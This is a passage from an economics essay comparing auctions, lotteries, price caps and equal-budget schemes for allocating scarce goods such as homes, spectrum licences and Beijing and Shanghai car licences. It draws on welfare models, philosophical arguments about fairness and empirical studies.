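Someone who buys a flat to resell it has to guess what other people will pay later. The winning bidder has often guessed too high. This is called the *winner's curse*, and the Academy describes it as common among inexperienced bidders in experiments. If bidders expect AI to make land more expensive, flat prices will reflect that expectation, and people who want to live in the flats will have to pay those prices too.

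Speculators do the most harm when they can default on their debts. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 150 or 30, for an average of 90. A careful buyer with cash won't bid above 90. A speculator who buys on credit and has nothing to lose can bid 140, make 10 if the licence is worth 150, and default if it is worth 30. The speculator wins the licence, and the seller may not collect the full 140.

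### Radio licences in the United States

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so governments license frequencies to particular users. From 1927 the United States mainly used comparative hearings, in which applicants argued that giving them the licence would best serve the public. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the hearings as slow and expensive, with no good way to choose between equally strong applicants. Hearings for mobile phone licences in the 30 largest markets took more than two years.

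In 1983 the FCC began allocating some mobile phone licences by lottery. It received nearly 400,000 applications, according to Che and colleagues, and some winners made tens of millions of dollars. The economist Ronald Coase had argued for auctions in 1959, but Congress allowed them only in 1993, partly to reduce the budget deficit. The first auction, of ten paging licences in July 1994, raised $617 million.

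The FCC didn't use the VCG rule. Phone companies wanted licences for neighbouring areas, which were worth more together, and false bids can defeat the rule in that situation. Bidders also faced too many possible combinations to value them all. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee designed an auction in which bidding on all the licences stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Companies could change their plans as they saw prices rise, though they still risked winning only part of the set they wanted.

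According to an FCC statement, licensing took an average of 720 days with hearings, 412 with the lotteries that followed and 233 with auctions. These averages cover different licences at different times, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Auctions also attracted fewer applicants. The lotteries for 30 mid-sized mobile phone markets drew more than 5,000 applications, while 30 bidders applied for the first large group of mobile licences sold by auction.

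The auctions also raised money for the public, with the FCC taking in over $32 billion from 32 auctions by early 2001. Kwerel and Strack found no sign that phone companies passed the cost on to customers. Operators that had obtained licences through hearings or lotteries charged no less than those that had paid for them, since a company charges what customers will pay whether or not its licence was free. Similarly, a landlord who inherited a flat charges about as much rent as one who bought it.

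It is harder to tell whether the licences went to the right companies. Bazelon and colleagues suggest looking at resales, since a company that values a licence more than the winner does should soon buy it. They had found few resales by 1997. But in Che and colleagues' model, nobody resells after an auction even though some of the goods have gone to the wrong people. Where some bidders lack cash, few resales are therefore weak evidence that the licences went to the right companies.

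Congress wanted small firms to win some licences, so the FCC reserved one set of mobile licences for them in 1995. It let winners pay over ten years, owing only low-rate interest for the first six. Bids passed $10 billion. Even after allowing for the cheap credit, bids per person and unit of bandwidth were about 60% higher than in the previous sale, which was open to large companies. Two winners defaulted immediately, and the second-largest winner later sought bankruptcy protection, owing more than a billion dollars. Critics said the terms let bidders gamble on rising licence prices.

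The FCC told Congress in 1997 that 484 of its 608 licence winners were small firms, rural phone companies or businesses owned by women or minorities, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The number overstates how much went to small investors, because large companies could supply up to 85% of a qualifying firm's equity. Qualcomm and Sony, for example, backed NextWave, the biggest winner of the reserved licences.

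Neenan's *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (2026) reports that the FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023 and that Congress allowed one sale before restoring it. In that sale, in June 2026, seven bidders won 200 licences for about $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026).

### Objections to selling

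Some philosophers object to selling certain goods however well the auction works. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that what a good means to a society should decide how people get it. On this view medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified, and wealth shouldn't help anyone get either. Walzer's examples of things money shouldn't buy include exemption from military service, which drafted men could buy in the American Civil War by paying substitutes to serve in their place.

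In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel distinguishes two objections to selling things. One is that selling is unfair when people have very unequal amounts of money. The other is that putting a price on some things corrupts them by changing how people regard them.

Economists usually answer the complaint that auctions are unfair by pointing to the revenue. If the city gave the two homes to C and D for nothing, weighted welfare would be 50 × 1.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 105. Selling them to A and B and sharing the money equally produces 130, so by this measure the sale serves the poor households better. Dworczak adds that when mostly richer people buy a good, a government that favours the poor may want to charge more than the good costs to produce, because the extra revenue funds a larger equal payment to everyone.

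This reply works only if enough of the money reaches people, which in the example means returning more than three quarters of the revenue in equal shares. Otherwise the sale is no better than giving the homes to C and D. Governments often spend the revenue on other things. *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out Huawei* (Stan, 2026) reports that up to $3.3 billion from the 2026 spectrum sale will repay a Treasury loan for removing Chinese-made equipment from American phone networks. The public may benefit from safer networks, but people won't receive that money in equal shares. Auctions can instead remove wealth from the bidding, for instance by giving everyone the same budget of points.

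Sharing the proceeds of an auction doesn't answer the objection that selling some goods corrupts them, which would apply even if everyone were equally rich. If a town auctioned its medal for bravery and divided the money equally, nobody would be poorer, but the medal would no longer show that its owner had been brave. Selling a flat doesn't make it a worse place to live, so this objection is much weaker for homes than for honours.

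## Lotteries and prices held below the market level

The city could also give the two homes away by lottery. Each of the four households then has one chance in two, which is worth half of what it would pay for a home. Weighted welfare is 50 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.5 + 25 × 1.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 92.5. The auction produced 130 when the city shared the revenue equally and 30 when none of it reached the households, so it beats the lottery only if the households get back more than 62.5% of what the winners pay.

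A price cap falls between the two methods. If the city charges £30,000, then A, B and C all want a home, and the city has to draw lots among them. Weighted welfare is about 113 if the city shares the revenue and 53 if it doesn't.

### Prices against equal rations

The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with rations in 1977, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*. He ignored the revenue and asked only whether the good reaches the people who need it most, because societies seem to care about this for its own sake with things like basic food, shelter and legal aid. In his model, each person buys this much at price p:

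amount = A − Bλp + ε

A and B are constants. λ (lambda) is how much an extra pound matters to that person and averages 1. ε (epsilon) is how much more or less than average the person needs, so it averages 0. The ideal amount for each person is the average amount plus ε, which is what people would buy if they all had the same income. Weitzman scores each method by the average squared gap between what people get and their ideal amount. If need is unrelated to income, the result is:

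advantage of prices over equal rations = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

V is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies, and p is the price at which demand equals supply. Prices work better than rations when needs differ a lot, though large differences in income favor rations.

Suppose four people share a supply of heating that averages 20 hours a week each. Two of them feel the cold and should have 23 hours, and the other two should have 17. Each pair has one rich person (λ = 0.5) and one poor person (λ = 1.5). If Bp is 4, the market gives the rich two hours too many and the poor two hours too few. Equal rations leave everyone three hours from the ideal, so the market does better. If a shortage then cuts the average to 16 hours and doubles the price, the market's errors grow to four hours while those of equal rations stay at three, so rationing does better.

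Nobody can observe λ, but Weitzman shows how to calculate the advantage of prices from purchases. It equals twice the variance in purchases among people with the same income, minus the variance among everyone. Before the shortage, that is 2 × 9 − 13 = 5.

Weitzman warned that what happens to the revenue "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", as it is in the four-household example.

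### Willingness to pay as a clue to need

A city that wants to help needy households can't just ask them how needy they are, because everyone would exaggerate. It can find out what they would pay, but only if higher offers bring a better chance of a home. If low offers brought a better chance, everyone would make low offers.

*Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli 2013) considers a seller who wants a good to reach people with a particular trait. If people with the trait tend to pay more, selling is best, even if the seller has no interest in money. If they tend to pay less, the seller would like to put the lowest offers first but can't, so the best option left is a lottery among people with the same observable characteristics. For example, giving flu vaccine to people who meet many others at work prevents more infections, but such people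 probably earn less and would pay less for a dose.

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) adds the revenue that Weitzman left out. Each person has a willingness to pay, r, and a welfare weight that the planner can't see. But the planner knows how the two are related across the population, and so knows λ(r), the average welfare weight of people who would pay r. Willingness to pay is a clue to need, since people who would pay little for something essential are often poor.

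Dworczak gives a simple case with identical homes. Willingness to pay ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. The value to society of giving a home to someone who would pay r is then:

V(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ λ(t) dt + 2r − 1

If the planner sells to one more person, that person pays r. But everyone who would pay more must now get a discount of the same size, or they would pretend to be the new buyer. They make up a share 1 − r of the population, so the planner's revenue changes by r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. The integral is the total value of the discount to them, weighted by their welfare weights. If every weight is 1, V(r) = r, and the homes should go to the people who would pay most.

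### Why two prices are enough

A hypothetical city has one home for every two households, and the amounts households would pay for a home are spread evenly from nothing to £100,000. Those who would pay between £40,000 and £60,000 are mostly poor families with nowhere secure to live, and their average welfare weight is 3. Most households that would pay more are rich, and most that would pay less already have a home they like, so the average weight in both groups is 0.5.

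With £100,000 as the unit, V is 0.6 for a household that would pay £40,000 and 0.4 for one that would pay £60,000. The city would rather house the first, but it can't give the lower bidder a better chance. The most it can do is to give a range of households the same chance. The best design in this example has two options:

- buy a home for £50,000, with no risk of missing out
- enter a lottery in which half the entrants win the right to buy a home for about £33,300

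Households that would pay more than about £66,700 buy outright. A household that would pay £80,000, for example, gains £30,000 by buying but would gain only about £23,300 on average from the lottery. Households that would pay between £33,300 and £66,700 enter the lottery, and those below £33,300 do neither. Average weighted welfare is about £33,300 per household, compared with £32,500 if the city sells every home for £50,000 and £25,000 if it gives them all away by lottery. The second price adds only about £800 per household, even though the poor families' welfare weight is six times everyone else's.

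Dworczak shows that the best design in this model never needs more than two prices. The two options above have the same effect as tossing a coin for each household and offering it a home at either £33,300 or £66,700. The planner can describe any workable scheme as a random choice among prices, and the only limit on that choice is the number of homes. If a mix of three prices uses the right number, the planner can always drop one and adjust the odds of the other two without changing the number of homes used or lowering welfare.

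### Why the threshold is 2

In this model a single price is best for any number of homes if λ(r) is 2 or less at every willingness to pay. V then never falls as r rises, because its slope is 2 − λ(r). If λ(r) is above 2 at some willingness to pay, rationing is best for some numbers of homes. In the example, a city with homes for only a fifth of its households should still sell them all at a single price of £80,000.

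The number 2 comes from the waste in a lottery. Suppose the city sells homes for £50,000 and then adds a lottery that gives a half chance of buying at £40,000. The households that would pay between £40,000 and £60,000 enter. Half of them used to buy at £50,000, and now half buy at £40,000, so the city collects £5,000 less per household in this group. The households gain only £2,500 each on average. The other £2,500 is lost because some homes now go to households that would pay £45,000, say, instead of those that would pay £55,000. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a pound is worth more than twice as much to these households as to the average person.

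Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour make the same argument about sellers in their *Supplement to "Redistribution Through Markets"* (2021), where the half comes from the formula for the area of a triangle. They point out that people's valuations don't have to be evenly spread for this to hold, since any smooth distribution is nearly even over a small enough range. The half also appears in Dworczak (2025), *How to Allocate Money?*, which studies whether a government should give more cash to people who queue or fill in forms than to everyone else.

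Market data alone cannot establish whether λ(r) is above 2, because that depends on how much each person would pay, which surveys can estimate, and on how much extra weight a society gives the poor, which is a moral judgement.

### Taste, cash and income tax

A low offer is weak evidence of need if it mostly reflects taste. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) compares two people who would pay $500,000 and $50,000 for a house with two who would pay $10 and $1 for a cinema ticket. The person offering less for the house is probably poorer, while the one offering less for the ticket probably just doesn't want to see the film. So the case for rationing is strongest for expensive essentials and weak for most everyday goods, even in a very unequal society.

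The clue also becomes less useful if the planner can see people's incomes. Among people with the same income, what they would pay for a home depends more on taste, though it may still reflect poor health or bad job prospects. But knowing who is poor creates another reason to give things away. If the city can identify a poor group and can't send it cash, it may do best to give the group free homes.

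Akbarpour and colleagues derive a test for when every unit of a good should be free. For a group whose members all have the same welfare weight, the planner compares selling one unit to the highest bidder with giving it to a random member. If members would pay between £60,000 and £100,000 for a home, a random member values it at £80,000 on average, so free homes are best if the group's weight is at least 1.25 times the value of a pound of revenue. If they would pay anything from nothing to £100,000, the average is £50,000 and the weight must be at least twice that of revenue. Free provision is therefore easier to justify when everyone in the group values the good about equally.

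In this model, giving everything away by lottery is never best if the government can send cash to the group. Charging lottery winners a small price that everyone in the group would willingly pay is never best either. A full lottery is justified only when the planner values a pound in the group's hands more than a pound of revenue, and then the price should be zero. A real housing programme might still charge a little, for example to discourage people from taking homes they won't use.

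Many economists think governments should help the poor through income tax and leave markets alone. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, show that this is right under three conditions:

- people with the same earning ability but different tastes get the same benefit from an extra pound
- society's welfare weights depend only on earning ability
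- tastes are unrelated to earning ability

These conditions are hard to meet. Two cleaners may earn the same wage, but one has a chronic illness and has to cut back on everything else to pay for treatment. An extra pound is worth more to that cleaner, but an income tax treats them both the same. In a simplified version of the model, where some people can't earn at all, the best policy makes the first units of a good cheap and taxes large purchases. For housing, this might mean a subsidy on small flats and a tax on large houses. So intervening in markets can still be useful when there is an income tax, but this doesn't show that a lottery is the right intervention.

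### Resale and multiple entries

Suppose the city gives away the two homes by lottery and lets the winners sell. If C or D wins, A or B will offer more than the home is worth to the winner, say £55,000, so A and B always end up in the homes. Weighted welfare rises from 92.5 to 135, because C and D receive cash when they win. The outcome is the same as auctioning the homes at £55,000 and sharing the revenue equally.

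Resale therefore helps if the city wants C and D to be better off, but defeats the purpose if the city wants them to live in the homes. Weitzman noticed the same conflict with ration tickets. Letting people sell them benefits both buyer and seller, but the goods may no longer reach those who need them most. Condorelli considers a planner with the second aim and concludes that it must ban resale.

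Resale would also undermine the two-price design. Lottery winners could buy for £33,300 and sell for about £50,000, so households with no use for a home would enter too. If everyone who didn't buy outright entered, each poor family's chance would fall from one in two to one in four.

Che and colleagues favour resale because some people value a good highly but lack cash, but they also worry about speculators. In a simplified model, their best scheme taxes resale heavily enough to make speculation unprofitable and uses the revenue to pay people who don't value the good to stay out. They suggest that banning resale for a fixed period could also help.

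People can also cheat by entering more than once. Suppose 1,000 people want 100 homes, and 100 of the people each enter ten times under relatives' names. There are then 1,900 entries, and an honest person's chance falls from 10% to about 5%. If everyone copies the cheats, the chances are equal again, but the city has ten times as many forms to check. Cities that use lotteries for valuable things, as Beijing does for car licence plates, have to verify who is applying. Waiting lists discourage idle applications because applicants have to spend time waiting.

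### Whether lotteries are fair

Many people would prefer a lottery to an auction even if the auction scored higher on weighted welfare. John Broome's paper *Fairness* (1990) offers a reason based on claims, which are duties owed to a particular person to give them something. As the philosopher Sharadin explains, Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a cake should get half each. A home can't be divided, so two people with equal claims to it should get an equal chance in place of an equal share. If one person's claim is twice as strong as the other's, that person should get a two-thirds chance.

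Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defends using lotteries to allocate school places, a practice that had caused an outcry in England. Saunders argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it keeps out unjust influences such as wealth.

This argument depends on each person having a claim to the good itself. If the four households instead have equal claims to a share of the city's property, then an auction whose revenue is split equally treats them equally too. The lottery's advantage is clearer with a scarce medicine, where a patient's claim is plainly to the treatment and a small payment wouldn't make up for going without it.

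Broome's theory has the odd implication that the city would treat the four households fairly if it demolished both homes. On his account, fairness concerns only how well people's claims are met relative to one another's. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that equal treatment is perfectly fair even if everyone gets "none at all". Broome can say that demolition is wrong because it wastes homes, a separate fault from unfairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, thinks that fairness itself should require satisfying claims.

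Broome thinks it can be right to act unfairly. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway because doing so does so much more good. A city could accept that a lottery is fairer and still hold an auction if the revenue would do enough good.

Lotteries are harder to assess when claims are unequal. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and Ann's claim to it is somewhat stronger than Ben's. Giving it to Ann respects her stronger claim but leaves Ben without even a chance. Broome thinks a weighted lottery can be fairer overall because it gives both claims some satisfaction. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, replies that a fair outcome always takes priority and that a lottery's fairness counts only when outcomes are equally fair.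 On this view, Ann should get the dose.

Another objection is that nobody can measure claims precisely enough to set the odds. Sharadin answers that this does not affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. It is still a serious problem for a housing office, which has to choose some odds. Equal odds among people who meet a clear standard are much easier to defend to those who lose.

### If AI widens wealth gaps and makes need easier to see

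No study has tested how AI would change the choice between prices and lotteries, so any answer is an inference from these models. Suppose AI makes wealth less equal, and the city responds by changing the welfare weights from 0.5 and 1.5 to 0.2 and 1.8. If the four households would still pay the same amounts as before, weighted welfare changes as follows:

| Method | Weights 0.5 and 1.5 | Weights 0.2 and 1.8 |
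|---|---|---|
| Auction, revenue lost | 30 | 12 |
| Free lottery | 92.5 | 79 |
| Homes given to C and D | 105 | 126 |
| Auction, revenue shared equally | 130 | 112 |
| Auction, revenue given to C and D | 180 | 192 |

If inequality is great enough that the weight on the poor exceeds about 1.7, selling the homes and sharing the revenue equally is no longer better than giving the homes to the poor households, C and D. But the city can only do the latter if it knows who C and D are, and then it could instead auction the homes and give C and D the money, which is the best method under both sets of weights.

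Greater inequality strengthens the case for rationing when need is hidden, because λ(r) is more likely to be above 2 and Weitzman's V(λ) is larger. Better information about need weakens that case, and AI could provide it by combining records of income, health and housing that no official has time to read. If inequality grew and information improved together, the best policy in these models would be to sell scarce goods at market prices and give the money to the people the records identify as needy. If voters or the law ruled out such payments, the best policy would be to give those people some of the goods directly.

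AI might also make this harder. People would learn what the software looks for and try to appear needy, perhaps with the help of their own AI. AI could also write thousands of convincing applications for a lottery. The welfare weights may also not change as assumed in the table. If AI made food, medicine and legal advice almost free, an extra pound might matter less to the poor than it does now, even if the gap between rich and poor were much wider.

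## What car licences in Beijing and Shanghai show

How much a city loses by allocating car licences by lottery instead of selling them depends on how widely people's valuations differ, which can't be worked out from theory. Beijing and Shanghai provide some evidence. Both limit the number of new cars by requiring a licence for each one, but Shanghai auctions the licences while Beijing gives them away by lottery.

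### Two ways to hand out a licence

Shanghai auctioned its first licence in 1986, when few people owned cars, and moved the auctions online in 2008. Li describes a monthly sale of about 10,000 licences that lasts 90 minutes. Each person bids once in the first hour and can revise the bid twice in the last half hour, but only to within 300 yuan of the lowest bid that would currently win. Winners pay what they bid. The average price rose from about 23,000 yuan in January 2008 to 69,000 yuan at the end of 2012, and passed 92,000 yuan in March 2013, more than many small cars cost. The city raised 6.7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from the auctions in 2012.

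Beijing announced its limit in December 2010 and held the first lottery a month later. It gave out about 20,000 licences a month, and winners could not legally transfer them. A winner who didn't register a car within six months lost the licence and couldn't enter again for three years. In the first draw, 187,420 people competed for 17,600 private licences, so the odds were about 1 in 10. By the end of 2013 they were 1 in 100.

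Li estimated what would have happened if Beijing had held a uniform-price auction, because comparing Beijing with Shanghai would mix up the effect of the allocation method with other differences, such as Shanghai's better public transport.

### Why a lottery might have done better

Cars cause congestion and pollution, and the people who would pay the most for a licence may cause the most of both. Suppose one driver would pay 100,000 yuan and do 90,000 yuan of harm to others, and another would pay 60,000 and do 20,000 of harm. An auction gives the licence to the first driver, for a net benefit of 10,000 yuan, although giving it to the second would produce a net benefit of 40,000. In a 2010 survey of Beijing households, the poorest group drove 15,300 km a year on average and the richest 25,100 km. Richer people also tend to buy cars that burn more fuel.

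So an auction could be worse overall, even though it gives licences to the people who value them most. Li needed to know whether the extra harm outweighed the extra value.

### Working out what people would have paid

Nobody in Beijing paid for a licence, so Li inferred its value from car sales. Li mainly used monthly sales of 1,769 models in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Tianjin from 2008 to 2012. Nanjing and Tianjin didn't limit car ownership in those years, and before 2011 their sales had risen and fallen with Beijing's, so Li could use them to estimate how many cars Beijing would have sold without the lottery. The estimate for 2012 is 1.14 million, compared with actual sales of about 520,000. When Li dropped the assumption that sales in the cities would have kept moving together, the estimate fell to about 885,000.

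In Shanghai, a first-time buyer had to pay for both the car and the licence, so the drop in sales there shows how strongly buyers react to a higher total price. Li used Ford Motor Company surveys of new-car buyers, which show how the reaction varies with income. In 2012, households earning more than 144,000 yuan a year made up 14% of Beijing's households but 32% of its new-car buyers.

Li combined these data in a model of which car, if any, each household would choose. A household's willingness to pay for a licence is what it would gain by buying its favourite car instead of going without. If a family would pay up to 250,000 yuan for a car that costs 180,000, a licence is worth 70,000 yuan to it.

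The model predicts that a uniform-price auction in Shanghai in 2012 would have produced a price of 53,020 yuan, almost exactly the lowest winning bid of 52,800. This match is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because Li fitted it so that the number of licences people wanted at Shanghai's actual prices matched the number on sale.

### The cost of Beijing's lottery

In Li's 2014 draft, a uniform-price auction of the 259,800 licences that Beijing issued in 2012 would have set a price of 82,210 yuan. The results, in billions of yuan, are:

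| | Lottery | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the licences to the people who get them | 5.4 | 48.4 |
| Harm to others over the next 15 years | 33.0 | 40.2 |
| Net benefit | −27.6 | 8.1 |

The lottery lost 43 billion yuan by giving licences to people who valued them less than others did, and saved 7 billion in congestion and pollution, for a net loss of about 36 billion. The auction would have raised 21 billion yuan for the city, more than its 17 billion in public transport subsidies. That 21 billion is already part of the 48.4 billion, since buyers would have paid it out of the value they received, so adding it to the net loss would count it twice. In the version Li published in 2018, the net loss is 30 billion yuan and the revenue is nearly 20 billion.

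The lottery's net benefit is negative because many winners valued their cars at less than the harm the cars caused. Li estimates that Beijing should have issued only about 126,000 licences if cars last 15 years, or 184,000 if they last ten. *Welfare Analysis of the Vehicle Quota System in China* also finds that the effect of limiting car numbers depends on how long cars are assumed to last. This assumption matters much less for comparing the lottery with the auction, because the auction's net benefit is 36 to 38 billion yuan higher whether cars last 10 or 15 years.

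### What lottery entrants said they would pay

In late 2015 and early 2016, for *The Welfare Cost of Beijing’s Lottery Policy*, Qin, Quan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 937 people who had entered the lottery, including 180 winners. They asked how much each person would bid for a licence in a uniform-price auction. Winners would bid 10,125 yuan on average and losers 4,333. Since the draw was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand, so Qin and colleagues assumed that losers would value a licence as much as winners did once they had owned a car.

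By February 2016 about 922,500 people had won and 2.59 million were still waiting, so 26% of all entrants had won. An auction would have given the licences to the 26% who valued them most. Among the winners surveyed, the top 26% valued a licence at 29,840 yuan on average and the rest at 500. The gain from moving to an auction is therefore:

(2.59 million × 26% × 29,840) − (922,500 × 74% × 500) ≈ 19.7 billion yuan

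The first term is the value of a licence to losers who would have bought one, and the second is the value winners would have lost without one.

In the published version, Qin, Quan and colleagues (2023) raise this to about 32 billion yuan and call it similar to earlier estimates. The abstract doesn't explain the change. The estimated cost of limiting car ownership at all is 26 billion yuan in both versions, so the change probably comes from how they modelled the auction, not from the survey answers.

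The totals are similar to Li's but cover different numbers of licences. Li's 43 billion is for one year and comes to about 165,000 yuan a licence, while the survey's 20 billion covers five years and comes to about 21,000. Even the 32 billion would be only about 35,000 a licence if it covers the same period. Qin and colleagues point out that surveys usually produce lower values than actual purchases do, but the gap is only 11% to 23% in the studies they cite, far too small to explain the difference.

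A likelier reason is that 57% of those surveyed said they would pay nothing, although they had entered a lottery for the same licence. Qin and colleagues interpret many of these answers as protests against an auction. People who preferred an auction offered 20,792 yuan on average, while those who preferred the lottery offered 3,192. If the zeros were protests, the survey understates the loss. Li's figures could overstate it, since they depend on a model of what a car is worth to people who never paid for a licence.

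### Entering before needing a car

Both estimates ignore the effect of the lottery on when people apply. Entry is free and the wait is long, so people who expect to want a car in a few years have a reason to enter now. Liu, Li and Shen (2020), in *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, show this with two rounds of a lottery. Someone who doesn't need a car until the second round should enter the first if:

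β × (1 − π) × benefit of a car later > cost of getting one too early

Here π is the chance of winning in the second round, and β is slightly below 1 because people value later benefits a little less. Suppose the later benefit is 100, the cost of having a car too early is 60 and β is 0.9. If the second-round odds are 50%, the left side is 45, which is less than the cost, so the person waits. If the odds are 10%, the left side is 81 and the person enters. Poor odds therefore bring in more people who don't need a car yet, which makes the odds worse for those who do.

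Liu and colleagues, using Tianjin as the comparison city, estimate that Beijing households entered the lottery on average at least four years before they would otherwise have bought a car. Winners also bought their cars about six months early, probably because of the deadline. These changes in timing cost 58 billion yuan over 2011 and 2012, or 52% of the total loss compared with the best possible allocation. An auction would discourage most early applicants, since few people want to pay 80,000 yuan for a licence they don't need yet. Some might still buy early if they expected prices to triple in five years, as Shanghai's did.

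### The black market

Some lottery winners in Beijing illegally rented out or sold their licences. Daljord, Hu, Pouliot and Xiao write in VoxChina that rentals seem to be the most common arrangement, and that a court sentenced a former head of the city's traffic bureau to life in prison in 2015 for selling licences.

They estimate the size of this trade from the cars people bought. The average price of a new car jumped by about 20% in Beijing after the lottery began, but not in Tianjin or Shijiazhuang. Suppose that before the lottery people bought 60,000 cheap cars and 20,000 expensive ones. If a random draw then cut sales to 40,000, about 30,000 should be cheap and 10,000 expensive. If people actually buy 10,000 cheap cars and 30,000 expensive ones, at least 20,000 licences must have been sold. This is a minimum because the method misses sales where the buyer chooses the same car the seller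 would have chosen.

Other things could also have raised the average price. Daljord and colleagues consider whether the subway lines that opened in December 2010 led poorer households to give up on buying a car, but later openings didn't produce similar jumps. People replacing an old car didn't need a new licence, so they made up a larger share of buyers after 2011, and they may have been richer than first-time buyers.

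Illegal trade in licences reduces the loss from a lottery, as legal resale would. Daljord and colleagues estimate that the risks and costs of illegal dealing used up 7% to 28% of the possible gains, though they write elsewhere in the article that most of the gains were lost this way. Li thought such trade was rare because the registered owner remains liable for fines and accidents. If it was common, the true loss was smaller than Li's estimate.

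### Counting the gains of rich and poor differently

All these totals count a yuan equally whoever receives it. In Li's 2014 figures, auction buyers would have kept 27 billion yuan of value after paying the city 21.4 billion. If a yuan counts half as much for these mostly richer buyers as for the average resident, and lottery winners have an average weight, the lottery is worth 5.4 billion. With the same weights, the auction is worth 27.7 billion if all residents share the revenue equally (13.5 from the buyers plus 21.4 in revenue, minus 7.2 for the extra harm), but only 6.3 billion if the city wastes it. The lottery would be better if the buyers' weight were below about 0.47 and the city wasted the revenue.

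The weight on lottery winners may also be too low. Qin and colleagues cite research finding that winning a licence raised employment among women without children and increased the incomes of some poorer households. Few such households would win an auction, so most would benefit only from how the revenue was spent, for example on better buses.

Public opinion was against auctions. Li cites a 2013 survey of 800 Beijing residents in which nearly 70% wanted the lottery improved. Of these, 42.2% wanted to abolish it, 41.5% preferred a mix of lottery and auction, and 7.7% wanted to switch to auctions. In Qin and colleagues' survey, 87% of entrants preferred the lottery to an auction, although only 48% considered the lottery fair. According to a seminar abstract from the Institute for Economic and Social Research, winners were more likely than losers to call the lottery fair but no more likely to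 choose it over Shanghai's auction.

These answers don't show that people would reject an auction whose proceeds they shared. Qin and colleagues didn't tell respondents what the city would do with the money, and about three quarters of entrants would have got no licence.

### Mixed systems and changes by 2026

Guangzhou chose a compromise when it began limiting licences in 2012, auctioning half and giving away the other half by lottery, according to *Restrictions on New Car Purchases*, an article from the Chinese business school CKGSB. Tianjin, Hangzhou and Shenzhen later combined auctions and lotteries too.

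Rong, Sun and Wang (2019), in *A New Evaluation Criterion for Allocation Mechanisms*, judge such systems partly by how much a person's chance of a licence depends on their budget. Suppose 100 rich and 100 poor people want 20 licences, and the rich always outbid the poor. An auction gives each rich person a 20% chance and the poor none, while a lottery gives everyone 10%. If the city auctions ten licences and then raffles the other ten among everyone who didn't win one, each rich person has about a 15% chance and each poor person about 5%.

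Guangzhou still ran a lottery in June 2026, when it gave out 12,514 ordinary licences, 12,000 of them to individuals (卢 and 李, 2026, *广州6月普通车增量指标摇号配置指标12514个*). In November, Guangdong province announced that it would guide Guangzhou and Shenzhen to help families without a car who had repeatedly lost the lottery, taking into account how many years they had waited. *广东：引导广州、深圳进一步优化小客车指标管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026), which reports this plan, also links to a national plan from July to shift from controlling car purchases to controlling car use. Li had argued that congestion charges and fuel taxes would work better than limits on ownership because they target driving.

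Beijing has kept its lottery but now favours families without a car. In the June 2026 draw, families won 5,365 of the 9,600 ordinary licences and individuals won 4,235 (吕, 2026, *北京今年首次配置油车指标 超五成被“无车家庭”摇中*). Families submitted 528,855 applications and individuals about 2.55 million, so a family's chance was about 1 in 100 and an individual's about 1 in 600. The city also raised its total for the year to 180,000 by adding 80,000 licences for electric and other new-energy cars.

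Beijing's courts sell some cars with the right to a local licence, choosing buyers first by price and then by how often they have entered the licence lottery. *超1.1万人竞拍！2026年第二期京牌小客车司法处置结果出炉* (2026), from the Beijing news site 京报网, describes a November 2026 sale in which 11,504 people paid to bid for 506 cars. Bidding started at each car's appraised value and was capped at 150% of it. Bids reached the cap in the first round for 399 of the cars. When several people bid the maximum, the car went to whoever had entered the lottery most often, and any remaining tie went to whoever had registered earliest. This favoured people who had repeatedly lost the lottery and could afford the maximum price.

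## Equal budgets, points and queues

An organiser can keep wealth out of an auction altogether by giving every bidder the same points budget. Wealth still plays a part in Beijing's court sales.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used such an auction in 1981 to define an equal share of resources among people who want different things. In his thought experiment, castaways on an island where nobody owns anything each get the same number of clamshells and bid them for fields, trees and fishing spots. According to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes Dworkin's *envy test*, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle to their own. People may still feel envious, as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) points out, but a castaway who wanted a neighbour's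 bundle could have bought it with the same number of shells.

Giving everyone an identical basket would also pass the envy test, but an auction lets a castaway who hates fish spend the shells on fruit trees.

*Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains that Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Someone who consumes less and invests more may end up richer, but nobody should end up poorer because of bad luck in health or talent. Giving every castaway the same number of shells doesn't achieve this on its own, because one who can't walk has to spend some of them on getting around. Dworkin therefore added an imaginary insurance market, in which people decide how much cover to buy before they know whether they will be disabled. The amount they would choose shows how much compensation society owes.

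### Buying a chance of a job or a home

Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979) showed how to use equal budgets to allocate things that can't be divided, such as jobs or rooms in a hall of residence. Each person reports how much they value each option. A computer then gives everyone the same number of points and simulates a market in which they buy chances of getting each option.

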